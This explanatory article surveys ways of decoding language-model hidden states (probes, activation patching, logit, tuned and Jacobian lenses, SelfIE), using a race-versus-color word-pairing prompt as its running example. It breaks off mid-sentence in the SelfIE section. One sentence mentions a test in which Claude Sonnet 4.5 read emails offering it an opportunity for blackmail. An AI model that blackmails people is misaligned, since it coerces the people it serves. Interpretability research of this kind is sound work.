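# Decoding Concepts from the Early and Middle Layers of Language Models

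## What a hidden state is, and what decoding one can show

A large language model turns each piece of its input text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises that vector in a fixed series of steps, called layers, before it produces an output. A hidden state is the vector for one position in the text after a given layer. Hidden states carry the model's intermediate results, but a person can't tell what they mean by looking at the numbers. Since about 2020, researchers have developed methods that turn a hidden state into words, some by comparing it with the model's vocabulary and some by having a language model describe it. These methods are part of interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs.

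Ambiguous words are one reason to decode hidden states. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) gave versions of Meta's Llama 3 language models short lists such as "walkman, grenade" and told them to write either "white" or "black" after each word, using each only once. "Black" can name a race or a color, and the prompt doesn't specify which. The answer doesn't show which sense the model used either, because "black" after "grenade" could come from a stereotype about people or from associations with the color. If the hidden states at the word "black" differ with the sense, the right decoding method could show which sense the model represents and at which layer the difference appears.

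### From token to output

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Colosseum", for instance, takes four tokens in Llama 3.1 70B, according to Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and stores one fixed vector for each, the input embedding. Let $x$ be a vector with a 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else, and let $E$ be the matrix whose columns are the input embeddings. Looking up the embedding is then a multiplication:

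$$h^0 = Ex$$

At this stage "black" has the same vector in a sentence about paint as in a sentence about a census. Any difference has to come from the layers, and each layer makes two additions. An attention block brings in information from other positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one position at a time, transforms the result. For position $i$ and layer $\ell$:

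$$\hat{h}_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_1^{\ell-1}, \ldots, h_i^{\ell-1})$$

$$h_i^{\ell} = \hat{h}_i^{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(\hat{h}_i^{\ell})$$

The equations omit normalization, a rescaling step that real models apply before each block. The attention term runs only up to position $i$ because these models never let a position draw on later text. In the word-pairing prompt, "black" occurs once in the instruction before the list and again in a reminder after it. The hidden states at the first "black" cannot contain information about "grenade" at any layer, because "grenade" appears later, but those at the second "black" can.

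Every block adds its output to what was there before, so the last hidden state at a position is a plain sum of the input embedding and everything the blocks contributed:

$$h_i^{L} = h_i^0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left( \mathrm{attention\ output}_i^{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP\ output}_i^{\ell} \right)$$

This running sum is the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it as a communication channel that computes nothing itself but lets layers pass information to one another. Whatever a block adds stays in the stream unless a later block removes it, and they saw hints that some attention heads (the parallel units of an attention block) and some MLP neurons remove information in this way. They also note that the stream at one position often holds information about other tokens. The hidden state at "black" can therefore include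 information about neighboring words, and a method that describes it may be correct when it returns something about them.

An output projection, the matrix $W_U$, turns the last hidden state into a prediction. $W_U$ has one row per vocabulary token. The dot product of a row with the hidden state gives that token's score, or logit, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

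$$y = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U h^{L})$$

The model predicts the next word at every position, including those in the middle of the prompt. By the last layers, the hidden state at the first "black" therefore has to support a guess at the next word of the instruction, which is "and". Predicting the next word is a different task from recording what "black" means, which is one reason to look for word meanings in earlier layers.

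How much earlier depends on the model's size. Most of the evidence on race comes from two versions of Llama 3, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists their dimensions. The 8B model (8 billion parameters) has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, and the 70B model has 80 layers and hidden states of 8,192. A 40-token prompt thus produces 1,280 hidden states in the smaller model and 3,200 in the larger. "Early layers" means roughly the first third, about layers 1 to 11 in the 8B model and 1 to 27 in the 70B model, though studies draw this line in different places.

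### Probes and activation patching

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a chosen label from hidden states. It needs a labeled collection of hidden states from one layer of the subject model, the model under study. To test for race, one might collect the hidden state at "black" from a few thousand sentences, half of them plainly about people and half about colors. A linear probe then learns one weight for each dimension of the vector:

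$$p(\text{race} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. What comes back is an accuracy on sentences that the probe did not train on and, if the researcher repeats the exercise at every layer, a curve of accuracy against depth. The subject model only supplies the vectors. It plays no part in the probe's verdict.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, argues that a probe's accuracy is hard to interpret on its own. Probes recover a fair amount even from models with random weights, so 87.8 percent might be high or low. One remedy is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels, which it can only memorize, and subtract that score from the real one. The researcher must also name the property beforehand, so a probe trained to distinguish race from color cannot reveal a third reading. And the probe may succeed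 by using other information that predicts the property. In an example from *Beyond Decodability* (2026), a probe for grammatical category scores well because it identifies the word and infers the category from that. A race probe could similarly rely on a neighboring "paint" or "voters". *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) sets a stricter standard for saying that a hidden state encodes an answer. The linear readout must recover the answer, it must return the opposite answer when a minimal edit to the text reverses the facts, and control directions of the same shape must stay at chance.

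Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run of a model with one from another run and measures the change in the output. It requires no training and no labels, only access to the model's internals and a well-chosen pair of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves its internal vectors, runs the Colosseum prompt with one of those vectors substituted at the same layer and position, and compares the scores of "Paris" and "Rome". The result usually falls somewhere between the outputs of the two unpatched runs, so it is natural to express it as a fraction of the way from one to the other:

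$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{Colosseum}}}{m_{\text{Louvre}} - m_{\text{Colosseum}}}$$

where $m$ is, say, the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". A sweep over layers and positions gives a map of where the landmark's identity makes a difference. The prompts decide what the map can show. These two differ only in the landmark, so the patch says nothing about where the model handles, for example, the fact that the sentence is in English.

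The direction of the patch also matters. Inserting a vector from a run that shows some behavior into a run that lacks it tests whether the vector is sufficient to restore the behavior; the reverse patch tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to explain why the two tests can give different results. If the output needs both components A and B, restoring A alone does nothing, but corrupting A breaks the behavior. If either component is enough, restoring A restores the behavior, but corrupting A has no effect because B still produces it. Trained models do contain such backups, and in one study they cite, the backup restored about 70 percent of the lost effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a patch may also have no effect because the inserted vector does not fit its new context, and recommends control patches with unrelated hidden states.

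### Decodable, available, used

Suppose a study reports that Llama 3 "represents" the word "black" as a race at layer 8. This could mean that the sense is decodable, meaning that some procedure, possibly one that a researcher trained for the purpose, can recover it from the hidden state. It could also mean that the sense is available, so that the model's own later layers can extract it from that hidden state and use it. Or it could mean that the sense is used, so that the model's answer in the word-pairing task depends on it.

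In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish decodable information from information that later computation uses, and they trace the distinction to neuroscience. Researchers can decode the category of a seen object from activity across much of the human visual system, but only part of that activity predicts how people categorize the object. Like many authors, Hu and colleagues call anything decodable "available" and don't treat availability as a separate step. The narrower sense of the word is useful because several methods for reading hidden states use the subject model itself as the reader. Success with such a method shows more than a probe can, but it doesn't show that the model's later computation uses the information.

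Philosophers disagree about what it means for a model to represent a property. Harding proposed in 2023 that the model must, among other conditions, use the information for the task at hand and be able in principle to get the property wrong. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the condition about error and objects to tying representation to particular tasks. Readers can ask which of the three claims an experiment supports without settling this dispute.

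Decodability is the easiest to establish. It takes a probe, fresh test data and the controls above, and hidden states hold so much information that a positive result should rarely be surprising. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to three vision-language models and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the image contained a blue sphere. Probes on the best layer recovered nearly everything they tested with near-ceiling accuracy, including the sphere's size and material and the number and colors of background objects, none of which the question had mentioned. Probes can also succeed on early layers. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gave a language model sequences from a process with unseen states and looked for the best possible estimate of which state the process was in. A linear probe with enough dimensions recovered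 that estimate almost perfectly from layer 1 onward, but in the early layers probe accuracy did not track the effect of patching. Some of what a probe finds may be what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls "leftover" information, which earlier processing produced and no later layer uses.

A concept can be decodable from a hidden state without being available to the model. At the last layer, a model's preference for "are" over "is" depends on the hidden state $h$ only through $(u_{\text{are}} - u_{\text{is}}) \cdot h$, where $u_{\text{are}}$ and $u_{\text{is}}$ are rows of the output projection. A probe that separates singular from plural subjects can learn any direction $w$. If the hidden states of singular and plural subjects differ along $w$, and $w$ is perpendicular to $u_{\text{are}} - u_{\text{is}}$, the probe can be perfect while the verb preference doesn't change. Something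 similar happens during training. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports that in Pythia-6.9B, an openly released model with saved training checkpoints, the hidden states encoded the subject's number before the model's output expressed it. In the middle of the network, the attention and MLP blocks of later layers take the place of the output projection, and they too are sensitive to some directions and not others.

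Evidence that a concept is available to the model therefore has to come from running the hidden state through those later layers. A researcher can insert the hidden state into a second run of the same model and see whether the output reflects the concept. Sun and colleagues did this with a question that offers "race" and "color" as answers, and SelfIE, a method that has a model describe its own hidden state, does it with an open-ended request. If the researcher first trains the model that reads the hidden state, the result is weaker evidence, because the training may have supplied a link that the subject model lacks. A positive result also doesn't show that the model used the concept in the original run, because the second prompt asks about the concept and the original prompt may never have called for it.

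To show that a model uses a concept, a researcher has to intervene while the model performs the original task. The researcher changes what the hidden state carries about the concept, leaves the rest alone as far as possible, and checks that the answer changes more than it does under a control change of equal size. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) did this in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, using a task whose relevant variables are known exactly. They trained tiny models on strings of nested brackets, in which each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. Probes recovered how deeply nested each position was, with a correlation of 0.67 on the harder strings, but deleting the directions that carried depth did not reduce the models' accuracy on those strings. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut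 accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link cut it by about 1 point. These models have two layers with one attention head each, so the numbers may not carry over to large models. When Sharma and colleagues intervened inside the attention computation instead, depth and distance did appear to help steer attention, so a finding that a model doesn't use a concept applies only to the intervention tried.

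Earlier studies of language models gave mixed evidence on whether decodable properties affect a model's predictions. Belinkov describes one study in which adjusting hidden states along a probe's directions improved a model's subject-verb agreement, and another in which removing highly decodable properties often did little harm to a model's predictions. Low probe accuracy also doesn't prove that a hidden state is irrelevant to the output. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found middle-layer hidden states that flipped the count when patched, although probes could recover little about the count from them.

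The architecture alone can show that a model cannot use the information in a particular hidden state. Llama 3 8B writes its word pairings at the end of the prompt, and only attention can carry information there from the position of "black". Layer 32 is the last layer with attention, so the hidden state at "black" after that layer cannot affect the pairings, whatever a probe finds in it. If race influences the answer through that word, the information must leave that position earlier.

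## Reading hidden states through the model's output vocabulary

After its last layer, a language model uses the output projection $W_U$ to turn the hidden state into words. A lens applies the same projection to a hidden state from an earlier layer and returns a ranked list of tokens. Unlike a probe, a lens can return a word that the researcher hadn't thought to look for. However, training fits $W_U$ only to the last layer, so it may not suit hidden states from other layers. The logit lens doesn't correct for this mismatch, while the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens are designed to correct for it.

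### The logit lens

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 and tried it on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. It is the model's own final step, taken early:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h^{\ell}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h^{\ell}))$$

Here norm is the model's final normalization. As Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, the logit lens sets the later layers' additions to the residual stream to zero. This is reasonable if the later layers add little on average and all layers use the same coordinates as the output, so that a direction that raises the score of "Paris" after the last layer also represents Paris at layer 10.

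Suppose, as an invented example, that hidden states have two dimensions, the vocabulary has three tokens, and normalization has no effect. The hidden state is $h = (1.0, 0.5)$, and the rows of $W_U$ are (0.2, 1.0) for "race", (1.0, 0.0) for "color" and (1.2, 0.6) for "the". The dot products are 0.7, 1.0 and 1.5, and the softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.22, 0.30 and 0.49, so the top word is "the".

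The lens worked fairly well on GPT-2, where its probabilities moved steadily toward the model's final prediction from layer to layer. Results were worse on other open models. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even with an extended version that keeps the model's last layer in place. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, in more than half of the layers, the top word was often the input token. A lens with this fault would return "black" at the position of "black" in the word-pairing prompt, which wouldn't show which sense of the word the model had used.

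The logit lens is also consistently biased toward some words. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias by averaging the probability that the lens gave each token over a large body of text, doing the same for the model's final output, and computing the divergence between the two averages, which would be zero for an unbiased lens. The divergence was 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different size, differ by 0.0068 bits on this measure. A high rank for "race" at a middle layer may therefore mean little until the researcher checks how high "race" ranks on unrelated text.

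Belrose and colleagues attribute these failures partly to a change in coordinates between layers. In Pythia 12B, two dimensions with extreme values appear at layer 4 and dominate the statistics of the hidden states from then on. Even without those two dimensions, the statistics differ more between layers that are farther apart, and in many models they change sharply at the last layer, whose hidden states $W_U$ is trained to decode.

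### The tuned lens

The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, which Belrose and colleagues call a translator. It consists of a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h^{\ell}) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h^{\ell} + b_\ell)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ can rotate and stretch the hidden state into the last layer's coordinates, and the constant $b_\ell$ can stand in for what the later layers add on average. The method assumes that such a linear map is enough to translate between the layers. Training adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ and leaves the model unchanged. It starts from a translator that leaves the hidden state as it is, then runs for 250 steps to bring the lens's output as close as possible to the model's final output on the same text. For Llama 3 8B, each $A_\ell$ would have about 17 million entries.

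Belrose and colleagues compared the two lenses by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a prediction is spread across. Across the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity at every layer, and its results varied less between independently trained models. It also had lower perplexity on BLOOM 560M, with or without the model's last layer, and much less bias on GPT-Neo-2.7B.

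A translator trained for one layer usually works on neighboring layers with a modest loss. Translators can also transfer between models. A set that Belrose and colleagues trained on LLaMA 13B worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, with an extra divergence of at most 0.3 bits per byte of text. This helps when comparing a base model with its aligned version, because if we use the same translators on both, differences between the readings can't come from differences in lens training.

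### Whether the translator supplies what the layer lacks

A lens scores well on both perplexity and bias when it matches the model's final output. A translator could achieve this by adding information that the layer doesn't contain. Suppose that in the invented example $A$ leaves the hidden state unchanged and $b$ is (-0.8, 0.4). The lens then projects (0.2, 0.9) instead of (1.0, 0.5), and the probabilities become 0.43 for "race", 0.20 for "color" and 0.37 for "the". The top word has changed from "the" to "race", though the hidden state is the same. The translator raises the score of "race" by 0.24 and lowers the other two by 0.80 and 0.72, whatever hidden state it receives. Even for a vector of zeros, the lens gives "race" a probability of 0.58.

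One of Belrose and colleagues' two replies is that the translator learns from the model's own output rather than from human labels, so training doesn't reward it for learning anything beyond what the model has learned. This addresses the concern that the translator could add facts the model never computes, but a translator for layer 8 could still learn what layers 9 to 32 usually do.

They also replied with an experiment. They searched for the directions in the hidden state whose removal most changed the tuned lens's output, then removed the same directions inside the running model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89, and every direction that strongly affected the lens's output also affected the model's. This is good evidence that the lens relies on parts of the hidden state that the model also uses. But the experiment tests only the parts of a reading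 that vary with the hidden state, so it doesn't test $b$, which is constant. In a related test on Pythia 160M, removing information changed the lens's and the model's outputs in similar ways at late layers, but in less similar ways at early ones.

Results in an appendix to the same paper favor the objection. Belrose and colleagues took vectors from the attention weights of a small Pythia model, passed them through each lens, and scored how closely related the top tokens were in meaning. The scores averaged 0.116 with the logit lens and 0.167 with the tuned lens, while randomized weights scored 0.070 and 0.116. Because randomized weights scored as high with the tuned lens as real weights did with the logit lens, Belrose and colleagues insist on random baselines.

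Later work found the same problem in hidden states. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, trained a tuned lens on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the layers, $A_\ell$ was almost the identity matrix, and removing $b_\ell$ made the readings nearly the same as the logit lens's. The tuned lens's advantage at those layers therefore came almost entirely from $b_\ell$, which doesn't depend on the input.

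A constant cancels when two hidden states are compared. Suppose the invented example has a second hidden state, (1.5, 0.0), from a sentence about paint. Under the logit lens, "race" minus "color" is -0.3 for the first hidden state and -1.2 for the second. Under the tuned lens, the values are 0.74 and -0.16. The first value is 0.9 higher than the second under both lenses. With real normalization the constant cancels only approximately, but a contrast between two sentences at the same layer is still much safer than a single reading.

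The matrix is a more serious problem because its contribution depends on the input. If hidden states that carry "Mars" usually precede the answer "red", training may cause $A_\ell$ to convert "Mars" into "red". Gurnee and colleagues saw this pattern on a prompt that the model completes with "red" after identifying the planet as Mars. The tuned lens returned "red" from 38 percent of the model's depth onward. Anyone relying on it would conclude that the model had the answer before it had identified the planet.

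### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues published in July 2026, also multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, but they compute the matrix from the model's later layers instead of training it. A small change to the hidden state at position $t$ and layer $\ell$ alters the last hidden state at that position and at every later one. The Jacobian is the table of these effects: the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the change in coordinate $i$ of the last hidden state per unit of change in coordinate $j$ of the earlier one. The lens uses its average:

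$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \geq t,\;\text{prompt}} \left[ \frac{\partial h^{L}_{t'}}{\partial h^{\ell}_{t}} \right]$$

$$\mathrm{JacobianLens}_\ell(h^{\ell}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h^{\ell}))$$

The average runs over source positions, positions $t'$ at or after the source, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text that resembles training data. Averaging over prompts removes effects specific to one context and leaves a hidden state's general tendency to make the model produce a word, now or later. For Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues stop at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noise. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

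The lens assumes that a linear approximation, averaged over many contexts, still describes what the later layers do with this particular hidden state. In the invented example, a matrix that multiplies the first coordinate by 0.2 and the second by 1.8 gives the same (0.2, 0.9) as the translator, and so the same probabilities. But because the lens has no constant term, a vector of zeros now gives each word a probability of one third. The reading "race" therefore depends on the hidden state's second coordinate, though the factor of 1.8 still comes from the later layers. The objection to the tuned lens still applies in a weaker form, because a Jacobian reading describes the hidden state together with the average sensitivity of the layers above it.

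Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whom Anthropic invited to review its paper, explains in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* why this should work better than a trained translator. A translator learns what the last layer tends to contain when the current layer contains a given concept, including everything the model will work out in between. A Jacobian measures the effect of adding an amount of the concept too small to set off further steps of reasoning, so the reading stays closer to what the current layer contains.

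In tests by Gurnee and colleagues, the Jacobian lens found more of these intermediate steps. They wrote six sets of prompts on which the model has to compute a known one-token concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, and checked how high each lens ranked that concept at its best layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets, with a modest lead over the logit lens on two-step factual questions and a large one on misspelled words, rhymes, translation and arithmetic. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on two of the sets. On the Mars prompt, the Jacobian lens returned "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths. The logit lens found "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below 58 percent of the model's depth it returned fragments such as "vah".

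The ranking reverses when the lenses are tested on predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens is best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens is worst, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider the Jacobian lens's poor prediction a virtue, since a lens that shows the output early tends to hide the steps that lead to it.

Part of the Jacobian lens's advantage comes from counting effects on later positions. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", an example from Nanda's review, the model looks up basketball at the word "Jordan", where the next token is "plays". A lens that accounts only for the next token is unlikely to rank "basketball" highly there. Nanda notes that versions of the Jacobian lens restricted to a single position beat the logit lens only slightly in the six-set comparison. However, much of the average may be useless. *Short Horizons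 and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that the large effects are concentrated in a few pairs of positions, mainly those that pair a position with itself or involve certain positions, and proposes discarding the other pairs as noise.

### Where Jacobian readings begin

In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, Jacobian readings are mostly noise. The top tokens almost never match the model's next token, the scores are spread much as chance would spread them, and neighboring positions share top words no more often than shuffled ones. All three measures change at about 38 percent of the model's depth. From there to about 92 percent, the lens returns words related to the text or the task, and in the last few layers it returns the next token. If these proportions carried over to Llama 3, relevant words would first appear at about layer 12 of the 8B model and layer 30 of the 70B model.

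Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the early layers lack content that the model could put into words or whether the lens misses it. The lens may miss it because the average linear effect on the last layer is a poor guide to hidden states that far away. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) offers some support for this explanation. It studies models that run the same block of layers several times. A lens aimed at the final state gave no usable readings on either of the two models tested. The lens worked when it was fitted by the same procedure to a nearer target, and interventions along its directions changed the models' answers as expected. Ordinary models don't loop, so this is only weak evidence that the early layers of Sonnet 4.5 might be readable with a closer target.

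One experiment that didn't use the lens suggests that the way the model represents its input does change at about 38 percent of its depth. Gurnee and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" and replaced the input embedding of the country's name with a blend of two countries' embeddings in varying proportions. They then measured where the resulting hidden state lay on the line between the states for each country alone. In early layers, it moved smoothly as the proportions changed. From about 38 percent onward, it stayed near one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. The model thus resolved the ambiguous input to one country at about the depth where the lens becomes useful. The ambiguity of "black" is different because it doesn't come from the input embedding.

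The early readings also contained some information. With an unblended name, the country began to appear in the lens after only a few layers. That may reflect little more than the identity of the input token, which other methods recover better.

### Interventions and replications

Each token has its own direction in the hidden state, the corresponding row of $W_U J_\ell$. Researchers can therefore write with the lens as well as read. To replace one concept with another, Gurnee and colleagues put the two tokens' directions side by side in a matrix $V$, read off the hidden state's two coordinates along them, exchange the coordinates, and leave the rest of the hidden state as it was:

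$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + V(\mathrm{swap}(c) - c)$$

where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. After an exchange of "spider" and "ant" it answers 6, though neither animal appears in the prompt. Over 50 such two-step questions, the exchange produced the matching new answer in 70 percent of cases on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and in 54 percent on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the hidden concept also disturbed the output about twice as much as removing the logit lens's or the tuned lens's direction for it.

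The "spider" direction might contain some of the direction for "8". To check, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the answers directly and compared the depths at which each swap worked. Swapping the animals took effect about 17 percent earlier, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it has the number. Nanda replicated the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, and finds the overall case convincing. But on some of his prompts, swapping the answers worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concepts, so this control may give less clear results on some models. He also expects the lens to miss some concepts and falsely detect others, and recommends it mainly for generating hypotheses.

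Two smaller replications reached conflicting results. *The Jacobian lens*, a chapter of an online tutorial, reports that the lens beat the logit lens on all six prompt sets, scoring 0.78 against 0.43 on misspelled words. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a post by a self-described beginner, reports that the Jacobian lens lost to the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in the smallest GPT-2 and at 22 of 23 in the next size up. The post's main test was recovery of the model's next token, at which Gurnee and colleagues also found their lens to be the worst of the three, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The post's other test is stronger evidence against the Jacobian lens because it scored tokens up to five positions ahead, which is closer to what the lens is for, and the lens lost there too. Neither test looked for hidden intermediate concepts, so the post doesn't contradict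 the six-set comparison, but it leaves open whether the method works on small models.

The same post shows how a lens can score well without decoding anything from the hidden state, because common tokens are often correct. With only the largest 1 percent of entries in $J_\ell$ kept, the Jacobian lens seemed to score best at 7 of 11 layers, but its top words were the same nine generic filler tokens, such as commas, across all 60 prompts.

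### Why lenses favor what the model is about to say

All three lenses measure how strongly a hidden state supports producing a token. The logit lens measures this for the next token. The tuned lens is trained on the next-token distribution, so a perfect one would return the model's final prediction at every layer. At the first "black" in the word-pairing prompt, for example, a good tuned lens should return the next word, "and", at the earliest layer it can. The Jacobian lens includes later tokens but still ranks words by how likely the model is to produce them. However, a model can interpret "black" as a race without any tendency to write "race".

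Gurnee and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving Sonnet 4.5 the same passage with different questions. One passage was a story set in the past. When the model was asked for the next word, its prediction fit the tense, but "past" never appeared in the Jacobian readings of the passage. The word did appear when the model was asked when the events took place. They found the same pattern with line lengths. The model can break lines at the right column when it continues a text, which requires some record of how many characters a line holds. Across 11 passages, numbers were almost absent from the readings during this task. They appeared when the model had to state the count, and swapping them then changed its answer.

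The word-pairing prompt resembles the line-breaking task in this respect, because it doesn't require the model to say whether "black" is a race or a color. The model may be using the racial sense of "black" even if "race" is missing from a lens reading.

A word can also appear in a reading without affecting how the model does the task. When Sonnet 4.5 read passages in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whether the model had to name the language, name an author who wrote in it, continue the passage or detect a switch to another language. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the hidden states changed the language the model named, and changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in Spanish and still detected a French sentence in it, so only some of the tasks relied on the representation that the lens read.

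### What a list of tokens leaves out

In principle, the full output of a lens retains nearly all the information in the hidden state. Llama 3 8B produces many more scores than its hidden states have numbers, so unless $W_U$ is degenerate, one could solve for the normalized hidden state from the scores. Information is lost when one reads only the ten or twenty highest-scoring words.

Gurnee and colleagues measured how large that loss is for the Jacobian lens. They approximated each hidden state by a sum of a few token directions with positive weights, and called the set of these sums the J-space. (*Understanding AI from the Inside* uses "J-space" for the range of layers where the lens works best.) In the middle layers, about 25 directions did better than random ones, and together they accounted for at most 10 percent of the variation in the hidden states. In the first third of the layers,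 almost none did better than random.

The small part that the lens retains matters more than its size suggests. For a set of concepts, Gurnee and colleagues split the model's internal vector into a part inside the J-space, with 6 to 7 percent of the variance, and the remainder. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, and swapped one item's vector for another's. The new item reached the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials when they swapped only the J-space part, compared with 5 percent when they swapped only the remainder, scaled to the same size. On two-step questions the difference was smaller, 61 percent against 28, but the remainder's success rate fell to 6 percent when they stopped it from re-entering the J-space at later layers. Most of what the lens drops therefore contributes little to what the model can report. Much of it is low-level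 features for syntax and bookkeeping, though the line-length result shows that the model may need dropped information for other purposes.

Reading through the output vocabulary also limits each result to a single token. When Sonnet 4.5 read emails that gave it an opportunity for blackmail, the Jacobian lens returned "black", because "blackmail" takes more than one token and the lens can return only the first. A researcher studying the word "black" could easily misinterpret that result. Gurnee and colleagues also built a template lens, which has a direction for each of about 12,700 whole words. For each word, they averaged the hidden states at the ends of passages that lead up to it, then adjusted the average to stand out from those of other words. This lens returned "blackmail". On 126 questions whose hidden concept took one to four tokens, it did about equally well at every length, while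 the Jacobian lens got much worse as the words got longer. But the template lens sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does, and the researcher has to choose the word list beforehand.

Even complete words don't show how concepts are related. If "race", "color" and "black" appear near the top of the list for a hidden state, the model might have interpreted "black" as a race, as a color, or as neither yet. The word "race" is also ambiguous, since it can mean a contest.

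## Asking the model to describe its own hidden state: SelfIE and Patchscopes

A sentence can show how the concepts in a hidden state are related, which a list of tokens can't. Language models can already summarize text, so SelfIE (Self-Interpretation of Embeddings) puts a hidden state in place of the text and has the model summarize it. Patchscopes, which a different group developed at about the same time, is a general scheme for inserting a hidden state into a second prompt. It includes SelfIE and the lenses as special cases.

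### The SelfIE procedure

Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, start from the observation that a model can summarize or repeat a passage without special training. Their method replaces the passage with a vector:

1. Run the subject model on the original input.
2. Save one hidden state, $h_i^{\ell}$, from position $i$ and source layer $\ell$.
3. Start a second run of the same model on an interpretation prompt, which contains placeholder tokens and a request to summarize or repeat a message.
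4. At the insertion layer $k$, overwrite the hidden state at every placeholder position $s$ with the saved one.
5. Let the remaining layers run, add the predicted token to the text, and repeat until the description is complete, with the same overwriting each time.

If a bar marks the hidden states of the second run, step 4 is

$$\bar{h}_s^{k} \leftarrow h_i^{\ell}$$

Everything else in the second run is ordinary text generation. The reader is the subject model itself, and it never sees the original input.

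Chen and colleagues mostly used LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, an 80-layer chat model from Meta. The user's message consists of five copies of the placeholder, and the model's reply already begins with "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". The researchers insert the same hidden state at all five placeholders at layer 3. A hidden state from layer 60 therefore passes through layers 4 to 80 of the reader, even though layers 4 to 60 already helped produce it in the original run. Each hidden state needs its own description, so reading every hidden state from even a short prompt means generating thousands of descriptions.

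In one example, the model answers a physics question about syrup. Descriptions of hidden states from early layers mention that the syrup glitters, others that it is thick, and others viscosity, the concept the question calls for. The sequence is plausible, but nobody knows the correct descriptions, so examples like this can't show that the method works.

A free-text description can be longer than one token, which is the limit for each result from a lens. But Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, point out that a description, unlike a token in a lens, doesn't come with a vector that researchers can remove or swap. To test a description by intervention, researchers must first construct a vector for it.

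SelfIE assumes that the model can interpret a hidden state from one layer when it is inserted at another. Chen and colleagues hypothesize that the layers share one representation because they all add to the same residual stream. The logit lens relies on a similar assumption, and the change in coordinates that causes problems for it may also distort a hidden state moved from layer 60 to layer 3. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) also notes that small changes in the length of the inserted vector can produce fluent descriptions unrelated to its content.

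Unlike a lens, SelfIE passes the inserted vector through dozens of nonlinear layers, which may compensate for a mismatch that no single matrix could correct. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives this as the reason for using a whole model to decode hidden states, but also notes that nobody trained the model to do so.

### What the relevancy score measures

A model that has just written "Mount Everest" may continue with "is a popular tourist attraction" even if the hidden state contains nothing about tourism. Chen and colleagues use this example to introduce their relevancy score. For each token $t_j$ of the description, they compute its probability with the hidden state inserted and subtract its probability without the insertion. The interpretation prompt $I$ and the earlier tokens of the description, $t_{<j}$, stay the same:

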